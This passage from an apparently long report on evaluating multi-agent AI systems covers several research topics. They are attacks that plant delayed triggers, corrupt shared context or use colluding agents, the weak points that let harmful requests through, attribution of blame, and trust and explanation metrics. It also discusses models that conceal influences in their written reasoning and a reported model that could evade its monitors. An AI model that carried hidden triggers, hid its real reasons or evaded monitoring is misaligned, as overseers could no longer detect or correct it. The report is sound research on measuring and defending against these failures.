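where H_global is the deviation of all participating agents and H_local is the deviation of the tampered ones. For example, an attacker might alter the risk agent's output by 0.3. If the compliance agent then deviates by 0.2, the customer-service agent by 0.4 and the others not at all, H_global is 0.9 and the ratio is 3. If no other agent reacts, the ratio is 1.

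The experiment has twelve scenarios of 100 requests each. Half of the requests contain the pattern that triggers the fault. The table gives the averages when no defence is used.

| What the attacker corrupts | Attack success | Malicious impact | Deviation of tampered agents | Deviation of all agents | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several colluding agents | 69% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
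| Shared context | 71% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Agents with delayed triggers | 60% | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

An attack counts as successful if the fault is triggered, the system completes the task and no defence blocks the attack, whether or not any money is misdirected. Malicious impact is a separate score from 0 to 1 for how badly the tampered run went. Half of the score comes from rule-based checks, such as whether the system used the right account, and half from language models that review the run.

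Corrupted shared context has the highest attack success, a single compromised agent has the highest ratio, and delayed triggers have the highest impact. The lead in attack success is only three attacks out of 150 (71% against 69%), but the differences in the other two measures are much larger. The 60% success rate for delayed triggers is also a poor summary, since it averages rates of 19%, 63% and 100% from three scenarios with only 16 or 17 attacks each. The samples are this small because the trigger skips most requests.

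An evaluator who read only the firm's final replies would have missed 94–98% of the manipulations, depending on the kind of attack.

### How the ratio can mislead

Collusion has the lowest ratio because tampering with more agents enlarges the denominator. Two scenarios in which an attacker tries to send money to the wrong account illustrate this. When the attacker tampered only with the customer-service agent, 42% of attacks succeeded, the impact was 0.17 and the ratio was 3.66. When the attacker also tampered with the risk and compliance agents, 74% succeeded and the impact rose to 0.35, but the ratio fell to 1.85. If five specialists took part in each transfer, the average deviation of an untampered agent rose from 0.18 to 0.24, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that the fault affected those agents less.

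The ratio can be at its minimum even when an attack succeeds. In one scenario, delayed triggers in two agents corrupted the firm's portfolio advice. Every attack succeeded, with an impact of 0.44, but the ratio was 1.00. The tampered agents could do the damage without changing what any other agent did.

A defence can also lower the ratio while barely reducing total deviation. IntegrityGuard, the strongest defence in the experiment, compares each specialist's output with its task and tool results, and replaces suspicious output with a blocking message. With one compromised agent, it cut attack success from 58% to 25% and the ratio from 3.91 to 2.89, but total deviation fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The fault did spread less, as deviation outside the tampered agent fell from 0.65 to 0.52. But the tampered agent's own deviation rose from 0.22 to 0.30, probably because a blocking message differs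 more from the clean output than a slightly altered number does. If it had stayed at 0.22, the ratio would have fallen only to about 3.4.

Deviation can therefore rise while harm falls. In one shared-context scenario, IntegrityGuard cut attack success from 86% to zero, while total deviation rose from 0.83 to 1.16. A blocked transfer is safer than a misdirected one, but it may differ more from the clean run. IntegrityGuard also spoiled a third or more of the harmless requests in three of the four kinds of attack, which neither figure includes.

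Language models' answers also vary from run to run, and the formula doesn't subtract this variation. Suppose each of five agents deviates by 0.1 between two clean runs. If one is tampered with and deviates by 0.3, but its fault doesn't spread, the other four still deviate by 0.1 each, so the total deviation is 0.7 and the ratio is 2.3. An evaluator could correct for this by running each clean request twice and subtracting the difference between the runs. Publishing the deviation of tampered and untampered agents separately, alongside the impact, would also help.

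The figures come from faults planted in one simulated firm that used an old, small model, so they are weak evidence of how far faults spread in current systems. The ratio also measures spread only from a known fault, so it can't detect a harm that arises when every agent works as its owner intended. For example, none of the kettle agents in the earlier sections was tampered with, so H_local is zero and the ratio is undefined.

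### Checks at the points where agents hand over work

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, look for failures of this second kind in simulated companies. They take a rule the whole company must keep and check whether it still holds after agents pass on work, information or permissions. In one simulation, five service agents could each compensate a customer up to a limit, and a shared cap applied to the total. Faced with an opportunistic customer, the agents together exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, which could happen even when each agent stayed within its own limit.

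Ma and colleagues count a broken rule as an interaction failure only if they can identify the point where agents interacted, explain how the interaction contributed, show that the rule was broken, and cite the steps in the trace that prove it. This excludes cases where one agent would have broken the rule anyway.

Their sales simulation shows how checking each handover can help trace an error to its source. In an example run, a finance manager says he personally leans towards an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. Agents then summarise the meeting, update a customer database, write a sales forecast and email the customer. Only 2% of the first summaries misstated the committee's decision, but 29% of the database records and 25% of the final emails did. The company should therefore start with the database's status field, where the error most often first appeared. Rewriting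 the email agent's instructions would come too late.

The share of bad outcomes doesn't measure how well a system catches its own errors. If agents make an error in 40% of cases and later checks catch three quarters of these, 10% of cases end badly. The share is also 10% if agents make an error in 10% of cases and none are caught. The second system has no protection if its agents get worse.

Ma and colleagues found big differences of this sort. The sales workflow caught 60 of 96 handover errors before they reached the customer. In 90 runs of another simulation, an agent asked a specialist for information on behalf of someone who wasn't allowed to see all of it. The specialist disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the first agent passed it on 70 times. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but it never did.

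The researchers designed these simulations to provoke particular failures, so the rates don't estimate how often those failures occur in real companies. Comparing the models is more informative. Ma and colleagues tested ten models in each of five simulations, and none was the safest in all five. The average rank correlation between simulations was only 0.36, so a model's result on one interaction test is a poor guide to its result on another.

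To check a diagnosis, Ma and colleagues repaired the suspected handover and ran the simulation again. When they attached the person's permissions to the request for information, the agents leaked nothing in 20 runs and still answered all 20 requests. Across the five simulations, the original failures occurred in 3 of 100 runs after repair. They tested the repairs on only one model, but testing a suspected cause by changing it gives much better evidence than finding a plausible explanation in a trace.

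The diagnoses came from an auditing agent that read the traces. In a test with 100 traces, it found all 44 planted failures, but it also reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces with no planted failure. Some of those reports may have been correct, because the agent could report any broken rule. In the runs after repair, it reported 30 problems that the researchers hadn't been looking for, and a case-by-case review dismissed only two as unproven. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the auditor's false-alarm rate until someone has judged each extra finding.

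### Which agent could have stopped a harmful request

Attack success rate has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show which safeguard failed. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems, one built with Magentic-One and the other with LangGraph, that carried out the same harmful request. In the Magentic-One system, the planning agent noticed the harmful intent, but the worker agent saw only a fragment of the task and completed it. In the LangGraph system, the planner missed the harmful intent and a worker refused, but the planner then gave the task to another worker, which complied.

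Arora and colleagues sort every run by which agent objected and whether the others respected the objection. The table shows the main results for agents running on GPT-4o in SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful tasks on copies of real websites.

| Result | Magentic-One | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Planner stopped the task | 3% | 52% |
| Worker stopped the task | 30% | 16% |
| No agent objected | 66% | 30% |
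| System fully completed the harmful task | 34% | 17% |

In about half of the Magentic-One runs without an objection, the system failed to complete the task. Some of its apparent safety therefore came from a lack of skill, and a more capable model could do more harm even if it refused just as often.

Arora and colleagues partly blame the small instructions that Magentic-One gives its workers, such as "click button", which hide the purpose of the task. Their figures give this explanation only limited support. In both systems, workers stopped just under a third of the tasks that got past the planner, even though LangGraph gives its workers larger pieces of work. The main difference was in the planners. The comparison of workers isn't decisive, because LangGraph's planner had probably already removed the most obviously harmful tasks. A better test would change only the size of the instructions.

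The weak point also depends on the model. On AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, LangGraph's planner stopped 79% of tasks with GPT-4o but only 43% with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. With the smaller model, Magentic-One's planner stopped none, while its workers stopped 82%. A company that replaces its model therefore needs to repeat the diagnosis, even if the overall success rate barely changes. A language model made all these classifications by reading the traces, so its errors could attribute a fault to the wrong agent.

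### Tracing a failure to one step

After a failure, an investigator can ask which step to correct. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive step as one whose correction would have prevented the failure if the run had continued from there. The visible symptom, such as a wrong final answer, may appear much later. One failed run can contain several decisive steps, and *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest.

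People find it hard to locate the source of a fault by reading a trace, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that human annotators often disagree about which step to blame. The paper uses a language model to estimate what would have happened after a correction, without running the system again. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods that identify causes from those that identify only what accompanied the failure. A judge that only reads the trace may be doing the second without anyone noticing.

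*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) traces a failure to its source by rerunning the system. It has the same agent redo the suspected step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. This takes many reruns because agents behave partly at random. If a system fails in 60% of reruns with the original step and 20% with a different one, the original step raises the failure rate by 40 percentage points. But a single success after a correction proves little, since 40% of reruns succeed even with the original step. The researchers validated the method on synthetic failures with known causes, which are probably easier to trace than failures in a live system.

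### Dividing blame between agents

Blaming a single step can be misleading when a harm needs two agents. For example, agent A might replace a supplier's account number with a fraudster's, while agent B lowers the fraud score of a £10,000 payment to that supplier. If only A misbehaves, the fraud check stops the payment, and if only B does, the money still goes to the supplier. Correcting either agent would prevent the loss, so both steps are decisive, but a rule that selects the earliest decisive step blames only A.

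The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a total among the members of a group, gives both agents a share:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of agents, and v(S) is the harm when the agents in group S act as they actually did and all the others act safely. The sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i. The result is the harm agent i adds when the agents join the group one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

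Two agents can be ordered in only two ways. In each order, the first agent adds nothing and the second adds £10,000, so each agent's average is £5,000, or half the blame.

Half the blame each would also be the answer if A and B had each stolen £5,000 independently. An interaction term can tell these cases apart:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither).

| Case | Loss from A alone | Loss from B alone | Loss from both | Blame for each | Interaction |
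|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both agents | £0 | £0 | £10,000 | £5,000 | +£10,000 |
| Harms are independent | £5,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 | £0 |
| Either agent is enough | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 | −£10,000 |

The three cases have identical Shapley values but need different repairs. Fixing either agent alone prevents the whole loss in the first case, half of it in the second and none of it in the third. An investigator looking for a decisive step in the third case would therefore not find one. Only the interaction term shows that neither agent in the first case causes harm on its own.

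The kettle market is an example of the first case with three agents. Together they overcharge buyers by £540 for every 90 kettles, but if any one of them charged £22, it would take all the sales and the overcharge would disappear. Each agent's Shapley value is £180, but replacing any one of them would save the full £540. A regulator who read the Shapley value as the benefit of replacing one agent would therefore underestimate that benefit by two thirds.

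### Attributing extreme events to actions

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value to score how much each action contributed to extreme events in three simulations: an economy, a financial market and a social network. An extreme event occurs when a measure of instability, such as the volatility of inflation or the spread of opinions, passes a threshold set by experts. To calculate the scores, the researchers rerun the events with some actions replaced by safe ones, for example by having a trader hold its shares instead of selling them. They then add up the scores by agent, by time and by type of behaviour.

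In the economy, most of the risk built up early. When accumulated risk reached 90% of the threshold, 46–79% of the time before the event still remained, depending on the model. In the social network, almost no time remained at that point, so giving an early warning would have been much harder.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They base this on the Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions, which averaged between 0.33 and 0.61 across models and simulations. This is weak evidence, because the coefficient would be 0.5 even if half the agents contributed equally and the other half contributed nothing.

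To check the scores, the researchers replaced the three highest-scoring actions and measured the fall in risk. In the market with GPT-4o mini agents, risk fell by 38%, compared with 0.5% when they replaced three random actions. Their method produced the largest fall in 10 of 15 combinations of model and simulation, and AgenTracer, another counterfactual method, did better in the other five. In the economy with Qwen-Plus agents, replacing the three highest-scoring actions increased risk by 32%. Two methods in which a language model read the record and scored the actions did about as badly as random selection in the market, which is a reason to distrust blame assigned only by reading the record.

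The check is not fully independent, because it uses the same simulator and the same safe actions as the scores. A bigger limitation is that the researchers replay the actions they keep exactly as recorded. If one trader's sale led another to sell, replacing the first sale leaves the second in place. The second trader may then be blamed for a sale it would not have made without the first.

This kind of replay would also make the forced price cut useless as a test of the kettle agents, because the rivals' prices would stay at the recorded £28 and the rivals could not punish the cut.

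The scores also take a lot of computation. With n actions there are 2ⁿ possible groups, so even 20 actions produce about a million. Tang and colleagues instead sample 1,000 random orders, which requires 1,000 simulations per action. An average event in their economy has about 340 actions, so it needs about 340,000 simulations. Each simulation takes little computation because it replays recorded actions. If the agents had to make every decision again, the analysis could require over 100 million calls to a language model. The researchers confirmed that 1,000 orders come close to the exact answer, but only in systems with 20 actions, because they could not calculate the exact answer for larger ones.

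Companies with a few agents can reduce the computation by assigning blame to agents instead of actions. Seven agents form only 128 groups, so running each group 20 times to average out randomness takes 2,560 runs. The agents can react to one another during these runs, and the same runs give the interaction terms for all 21 pairs.

### Provenance graphs and simulated alternatives

An investigator can save some of this work by first using a provenance graph to narrow down the possible sources of an error. The graph records which messages, tool results and files went into each output, so the investigator can follow the links back from the error and ignore everything unconnected to it. *DCFA* builds a similar dependency graph because methods that rely on a language model's own reasoning do worse on long traces. In a test by Ma and colleagues, a graph of agents, tools and documents reduced the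 text their auditing agent had to read by 22%, and the agent still found all 44 planted failures.

A graph can also show that three agents that seem to confirm one another all relied on the same report. But a link shows only that one output could have influenced another. In the kettle market, every price would be linked to every earlier price, and the graph would not show whether the agents were colluding or competing.

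Counterfactual simulation can trace a fault to its source by changing one agent's behaviour and letting the others react. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to simulated traffic. A language model queries the simulator for what would have happened without a certain vehicle, or if that vehicle had turned at a certain moment. After several queries, it writes an explanation of what the vehicles did.

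In ten driving scenarios, these explanations scored at least 7.7% higher for perceived correctness than those the same models gave without the simulator. Another language model gave the scores, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy than a repair that prevents the failure. The scenarios also had at most five vehicles, and the researchers had the software that controlled each vehicle. A shop that owns one of the three kettle agents has no copy of its rivals' agents, so in a simulation it would have to guess how they respond to a price cut.

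## Do good explanations show that a system deserves trust?

Many evaluators lack the access needed for reruns and simulations, but anyone who uses an agent can ask it why it did something. Some proposed scores therefore rate explanations, and the composite index from Raza and colleagues gives explainability its own weight. An explanation can make people feel better about a system, or help them use it better, without showing that the system is safe. To interpret such a score, we need to know whether it measures how people feel about the system, how well they use it, or how safe it is.

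### Feeling trust, relying well and deserving trust

Felt trust is a person's belief that a system will do what they need. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when they follow good advice and reject bad advice.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) adopts a definition in which a machine is trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it can keep that contract. A contract here is a legal or social expectation about how the machine will behave. A pricing agent can therefore be trustworthy for finding profitable prices but not for competing.

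Suppose two loan officers each decide 100 applications with advice from an agent that is right 90% of the time. Without the advice, each officer would be right 80% of the time. One accepts all the advice and the other checks it.

| | Accepts everything | Checks the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrong at first, agent right (18 cases) | Switches in 18 | Switches in 15 |
| Officer right at first, agent wrong (8 cases) | Keeps own answer in 0 | Keeps own answer in 6 |
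| Correct final decisions | 90 | 93 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes two measures that match the two rows of cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 18 cases in which the officer switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of the 8 cases in which the officer keeps the right answer. The officer who accepts everything scores 100% and 0%, while the one who checks scores 83% and 75%. The accuracy of their final decisions, a measure that 16 of the 22 studies report, differs by only three percentage points. To calculate the two reliance measures, researchers have to record each person's answer before showing the advice.

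### Ratings of trust

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people played a loan-approval game with advice from two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each participant used both models but saw only one style of explanation. Mean trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with more context and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that let participants ask questions.

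These figures measure felt trust, because participants rated statements about how confident and safe they felt. The game also logged their decisions, which could have shown how well they relied on the advice, but the published results are ratings. The sample is also very small, with fifteen people in four conditions, or fewer than four per condition on average. In a group of four, one person answering 5 instead of 3 raises the mean by half a point. Sunny calls the results exploratory.

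Higher trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. Miller therefore argues that researchers should vary how trustworthy the model is and check whether an explanation raises trust in good models and lowers it in bad ones. Sunny's two models make this check possible, but the published averages combine them. Suppose that, without explanations, people rated their trust in the good model at 3.2 and in the bad one at 2.8, and that interactive explanations raised these ratings to 4.4 and 4.0. Average trust would rise from 3.0 to 4.2, close to the reported figures, but people would be no better at telling the models apart.

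Sunny reports that experts' trust matched the quality of the two models, though a sample of 15 can contain only a few experts. But the participants' comments show that they accepted the bad model more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

Behavioural studies also give little support to the idea that explanations improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on examples or important features as having no effect on appropriate reliance, and note that researchers have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. Offering a second opinion and making people think before they accepted advice worked better. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so professional auditors might respond differently.

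People may also stop asking for explanations before they get a useful one. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for a concept that both sides already understand and that can serve as a bridge to the new idea. If the explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1).

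In a model with 1,000 concepts, an explainer and a listener need 10 attempts to find a bridge if they share 99 concepts, and 100 attempts if they share only 9. If each attempt takes a lot of effort, the listener can reasonably give up and rely on trust, even when the explainer is honest and a bridge exists. The model relies on strong simplifications, such as assuming that every concept connects to every other. Truong and colleagues worry most about language models that gain trust with easy but false explanations, because people may then demand fewer real ones.

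### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, try to detect over-reliance from people's answers instead of their feelings. Their trust coefficient is

T̄ = [I(H; M) / t] / [I(H; Y) / t],

where H is the person's answers, M the model's predictions, Y the correct answers and t the average response time. I is mutual information, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about another. If both halves use the same average time, t cancels and the coefficient is simply a ratio of mutual information. A value above 1 means that the person's answers follow the model more closely than they follow the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as over-reliance.

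Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and yes and no are equally common. If someone copies every prediction, their answers share 1 bit of information with the model's predictions, I(H; M), and 0.53 bits with the correct answers, I(H; Y). The coefficient is the ratio of the two, 1.88. Someone who is also 90% accurate but makes errors independently of the model has a coefficient of 0.60.

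Schmidt and Biessmann tested the coefficient on people who classified film reviews as positive or negative. Some saw plain text, while others saw three highlighted words that one of two explanation methods, LIME or COVAR, had identified as most closely tied to a model's prediction.

| Highlighting | Accuracy | Seconds per review | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 8.91 | 0.713 |
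| LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 | 0.961 |
| COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 | 1.215 |

The only condition with a coefficient above 1, at 1.215, was also the fastest and most accurate. The highlights evidently led people to accept more of the model's answers, including some wrong ones, but the model was right often enough that people still benefited. An evaluator who took the coefficient as a sign of harm would have removed the most useful explanation.

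The participants never saw the predictions and did not know there was a model, so they could not choose whether to rely on it. Miller considers that choice essential for measuring trust through behaviour. The coefficient is better described as a measure of agreement. In another task, sorting books into categories, it was 0.946 even without highlights, when the model could not influence anyone. It is therefore more informative to compare the coefficient with its value in the condition without explanations than with 1.

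The formula also ignores the direction of the relationship, so it can't distinguish complete distrust from complete trust. A person who always gives the opposite of the model's answer is as predictable from the model as one who always copies it, so both have a coefficient of 1.88.

### Coverage, fidelity and consistency

For multi-agent systems, Raza and colleagues propose three measures of the explanations themselves:

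- Coverage is the percentage of decisions that come with an adequate explanation.
- Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning or logic that produced the decision.
- Consistency is how similarly an agent explains comparable decisions.

An agent that adequately explains 950 of 1,000 decisions has 95% coverage. Raza and colleagues give no formula for the other two, but they point to existing tools for measuring explanation quality.

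Fidelity is the hardest of the three to measure, and coverage and consistency can be high without it. A hiring agent could explain every rejection by saying that the applicant lacked experience. If an evaluator counts this explanation as adequate, coverage is 100% and consistency is perfect, even if the agent actually rejected people for gaps in their employment. An agent that decides similar cases for different reasons would score lower on consistency if it explained them truthfully.

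None of the three directly measures felt trust or appropriate reliance, since no user has to take part. High fidelity is evidence that an agent reports its reasons accurately, which is one kind of trustworthiness, but it does not make those reasons acceptable. For example, an agent that truthfully says it rejected an applicant because of her age has high fidelity.

### The LExT score

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine fidelity with how reasonable an explanation appears. They call these two qualities faithfulness (F) and plausibility (P), and score each from 0 to 1. The Language Explanation Trustworthiness score is

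T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / [2(P + F)].

The formula takes the average of the two scores, P and F, and subtracts a penalty that grows as they move apart. It simplifies to 2PF/(P + F), their harmonic mean.

For example, Gemma, a small general-purpose model, scored P = 0.7942 and F = 0.2341 on questions about pain management. The average is 0.514 and the penalty is 0.153, so T is 0.362. Raising plausibility to 1 would lift the average to 0.617 but T only to 0.379. The penalty therefore largely prevents strengths from offsetting weaknesses, at least between these two qualities.

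The result depends heavily on the task. On questions about medical research, Gemma's faithfulness was 0.645 and its T was 0.690, almost double. A company therefore can't assume that a model that gives good explanations in one job will give them in another.

The way Shailya and colleagues calculate the components raises more serious doubts. Plausibility is the average of correctness, which mainly reflects similarity to an expert's explanation, and consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of that similarity over repeated or reworded prompts. Nobody rates how convincing the explanations are. Variance is also always small for numbers between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a model's explanation turns into gibberish and its similarity falls from 0.87 to 0.32, yet a model that alternated between the two would still have a consistency of about 0.93. All six models in the study scored at least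 0.96 for consistency, so even one with a correctness of 0 would get a plausibility of about 0.5.

Shailya and colleagues describe three tests of faithfulness. One checks whether questions derived from an explanation can be answered from that explanation. However, this test seems to have been left out of the published faithfulness figures, which match the average of the other two tests in 11 of 12 cases.

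In one of the remaining tests, a larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the original model scores higher if it changes its answer. In the other, the researchers remove keywords that the model identified as essential, and it scores higher if it answers that it no longer has enough information. Meditron, a medical model, did well on the second test in pain management because it tended to answer "Unknown" by default.

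The rewriting test is a particular problem for groups of agents because it rewards an agent for accepting whatever explanation it is given. The safety auditor that accepted a senior doctor's wrong treatment plan in Huang and colleagues' experiment might have scored well on this test. An evaluator who selected agents by LExT score could end up with a more deferential group.

### Whether models report their real reasons

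Language models can write fluent but wrong explanations of their own behaviour or another model's. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain the decisions of software agents playing a survival game. They tested each explanation by using it to predict what the agent would do after a change to the game, then ran the agent to check. In 41 scenarios, the explanations scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions were right.

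Asking the language model to reflect on its draft raised the share of correct predictions only to 18%. When the model had to test each uncertain claim on the player and drop the ones that failed, 46% of the predictions were right, against 20% for the best alternative. These percentages are not the share of true statements, because each explanation gets its own test and a cautious one may get easier predictions. Still, they show that an explanation can sound nearly perfect and be almost useless for predicting behaviour.

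Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text looks like a direct record of the model's reasons, but the underlying computation is so complex that nobody can simply compare the two. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains a common way around the problem, which is to introduce one influence that the researchers know about:

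1. Ask the model a question.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B.
3. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, count how often the reasoning mentions it.

If the hint changes 50 answers and appears in the reasoning for 15 of them, the rate is 30%. The reasoning for the other 35 omits something that affected the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Chen ran tests of this type with six kinds of hint and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews this study and another from Anthropic, which examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second study found cases where the model made up a plausible line of reasoning to support an answer someone had already suggested, and the model's written text did not reveal that it had done this.

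How often a model acknowledges a hint varies a lot with the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though with only one kind of hint. It also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly at work, they may be least likely to mention the influences that help them reach their owner's goal, such as a rival's habit of matching prices. This is speculation based on one older model, but evaluators could test it.

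According to the review of the evidence, written reasoning influences a model's answer more when the problem requires more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. Deciding to match a price of £28 is easy, so an agent's written reasons may have little to do with its choice. The pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues is some evidence against this, since changing an agent's written plan changed its price.

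Researchers use a separate term, monitorability, for whether someone who reads the reasoning can detect unwanted behaviour. A model could report everything it considered in one step and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a crucial factor elsewhere.

In September 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides reasoning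 inside unrelated text.

These results show that a score based on reading a model's reasoning can become less reliable when a company upgrades the model, but they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary use. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's new architecture worried them mainly because other companies might take it further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

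### Three honest explanations and one high price

Even if every explanation were complete and faithful, a harm between agents might not appear in any of them. Suppose the only rule each of the three kettle agents follows is to match the lowest price that a rival posted in the last round. All three now charge £28. When a shop owner asks why, the agent answers, "The lowest rival price is £28, and I match the lowest rival price."

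This explanation is complete because the rule contains nothing else. It is also faithful, which the owner can check by showing the agent a rival price of £25 and watching it post £25. The other two agents give the same explanation, and it is just as accurate for them.

Suppose the same agents had started at £22, the competitive price. They would have stayed there, and their explanations would have been identical apart from the number. Buyers overpay only in the first market, although the agents' rules and the quality of their explanations are the same in both.

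The harm can also disappear while two of the agents stay the same. If the third agent's owner replaces it with one that undercuts by £1 whenever the price is above £22, the price falls to £22. The first two agents still match the lowest rival price and give the same explanation as before. Their explanations don't mention collusion because it comes from the combination of three matching rules and the price at which they settled, not from either agent's rule alone.

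The agents would do well on every score discussed so far:

| Score | What it measures | Kettle agents at £28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | The owner's felt trust | High, since profits are good and the reasons are clear |
| Share of good advice followed | Part of the owner's appropriate reliance | High, since following the agent is profitable |
| Trust coefficient | Agreement with the agent relative to the right answer | 1, if the owner agrees and the advice is always right for profit |
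| Coverage | Share of decisions explained | 100% |
| Fidelity | Accuracy of the stated reasons | Perfect |
| Consistency | Similarity of reasons in similar cases | Perfect |
| LExT | Plausibility and faithfulness together | High, since the reason is both sensible and true |

These scores are correct. The owner has good reason to trust the agent to make money, and it does. But the buyers expect shops to compete for their business, and none of the scores measures whether the agents meet that expectation.

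Explanations can fail to reveal other emergent harms in the same way. If three employers use the same model to screen applicants, it may reject one person three times for an unusual CV. Each rejection can come with an accurate explanation, and the explanations will be very consistent. An evaluator might count that consistency in the model's favour, even though the applicant was turned down for all three jobs.

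An evaluator with all three pricing rules and a good model of demand could simulate the market and discover the overcharge. So in principle, the explanations together can contain enough information. But a score that averages separate ratings of each explanation doesn't combine that information, and no shop has its rivals' explanations.

### What explanations can reveal

Language-model agents usually take more into account than a matching rule does, and their explanations can show an evaluator where to look for harmful interaction. One way to get a useful explanation is to ask why the agent rejected an alternative. If an owner asks why the agent didn't charge £27, it might answer that both rivals would match the cut in the next round and it would earn less. This answer shows that the high price depends on how the agent expects its rivals to react.

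The owner can test the explanation in a simulation where rivals can't see the agent's price for an hour. If the agent cuts its price, the explanation is probably right. That result wouldn't prove collusion, but it would give the owner a good reason to test how the rivals respond to a forced price cut.

Such reasons are probably rare in what agents write. Well under 1% of the sentences in the plans that Fish and colleagues collected mentioned price wars, so a search of a small sample could easily miss them.

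Explanations can also show that an agent deferred to a majority. The moderator in the overheating-phone experiment might say that it changed its mind because seven of the ten other agents preferred slowing the processor. That would be a warning sign, because agreement among agents is weak evidence when they have all read the same reviews.

An evaluator can adapt the hint test to measure how often agents admit that the majority influenced them, using the majority's answer as the hint. Suppose reversing the majority while keeping the evidence the same changes an agent's answer in 40 of 100 cases, and the agent mentions the majority in its explanation in only 10 of those. An evaluator who relied on the explanations alone would miss the influence in the other 30. The test should include both right and wrong majorities, because agents may report helpful influences less often than harmful ones.

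Explanations can make a shared source easier to find. If three agents approve a supplier and all three explanations cite the same credit report, an evaluator can remove or change the report and see whether all three agents change their decisions. A provenance graph would also reveal the shared report, but an explanation can suggest how much weight each agent gave it.

This works less well when the source is the model itself. The judges on the panels described earlier often made the same mistakes, but a judge has no obvious way to detect that its error comes from training it shares with the others. Each judge's explanation may instead point to something in the text, without any deception.

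### What a score for the whole system would need

Raza and colleagues warn that a system can be uninterpretable even if each of its agents is interpretable. A score for system-level explanations would have to start from the joint outcome, such as the market price or the group of applicants whom every employer rejects, and measure whether the explanation identifies the interaction that produced it. It would also have to include people outside the system, such as the kettle buyers.

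Most importantly, the explanation should predict what would happen if the interaction changed. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of a single player by changing its situation. An evaluator could test explanations of a group by replacing an agent, hiding one agent's messages or reversing a majority, then checking whether the joint outcome changes as the explanation predicts.

The score should also subtract what people could predict without the explanation. Kim and colleagues found that familiar tasks can make explanations look more faithful than they are, because a language model can often guess the right answer from general knowledge. In a market, almost anyone could guess that prices will rise when costs do. A simple correction is

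G = (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

where a is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and a₀ is the share without it. If an evaluator tries 20 changes to the kettle market and a reader predicts 8 of the outcomes correctly without an explanation and 14 with one, a₀ is 0.4, a is 0.7 and G is 0.5. The explanation has closed half of the gap between the reader's initial knowledge and perfect prediction.

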